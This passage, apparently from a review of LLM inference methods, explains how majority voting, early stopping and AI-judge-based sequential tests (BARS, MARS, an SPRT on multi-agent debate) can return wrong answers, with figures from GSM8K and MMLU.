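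Voting can settle on a wrong answer even when the votes are perfectly independent. If the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three is right only 1.5% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further. Liu and colleagues state that BARS identifies a wrong answer with the same confidence as a right one if the wrong answer is more common.

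Agreement among runs can also mislead if the user polls them before they finish. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem on which 89% of runs at first favoured a wrong answer, and the correct answer overtook it only later. A rule that stopped once the vote looked stable would have returned the wrong answer.

Adding a judge helps only if the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) ran an SPRT on an AI judge's ratings of how closely three models agreed. On GSM8K, this cut model calls from 15 to about four per question, and accuracy fell from 99% to 97%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the SPRT ran to its cap on 99.5% of questions because the judge gave similar scores whether the models had agreed on a right answer or a wrong one.
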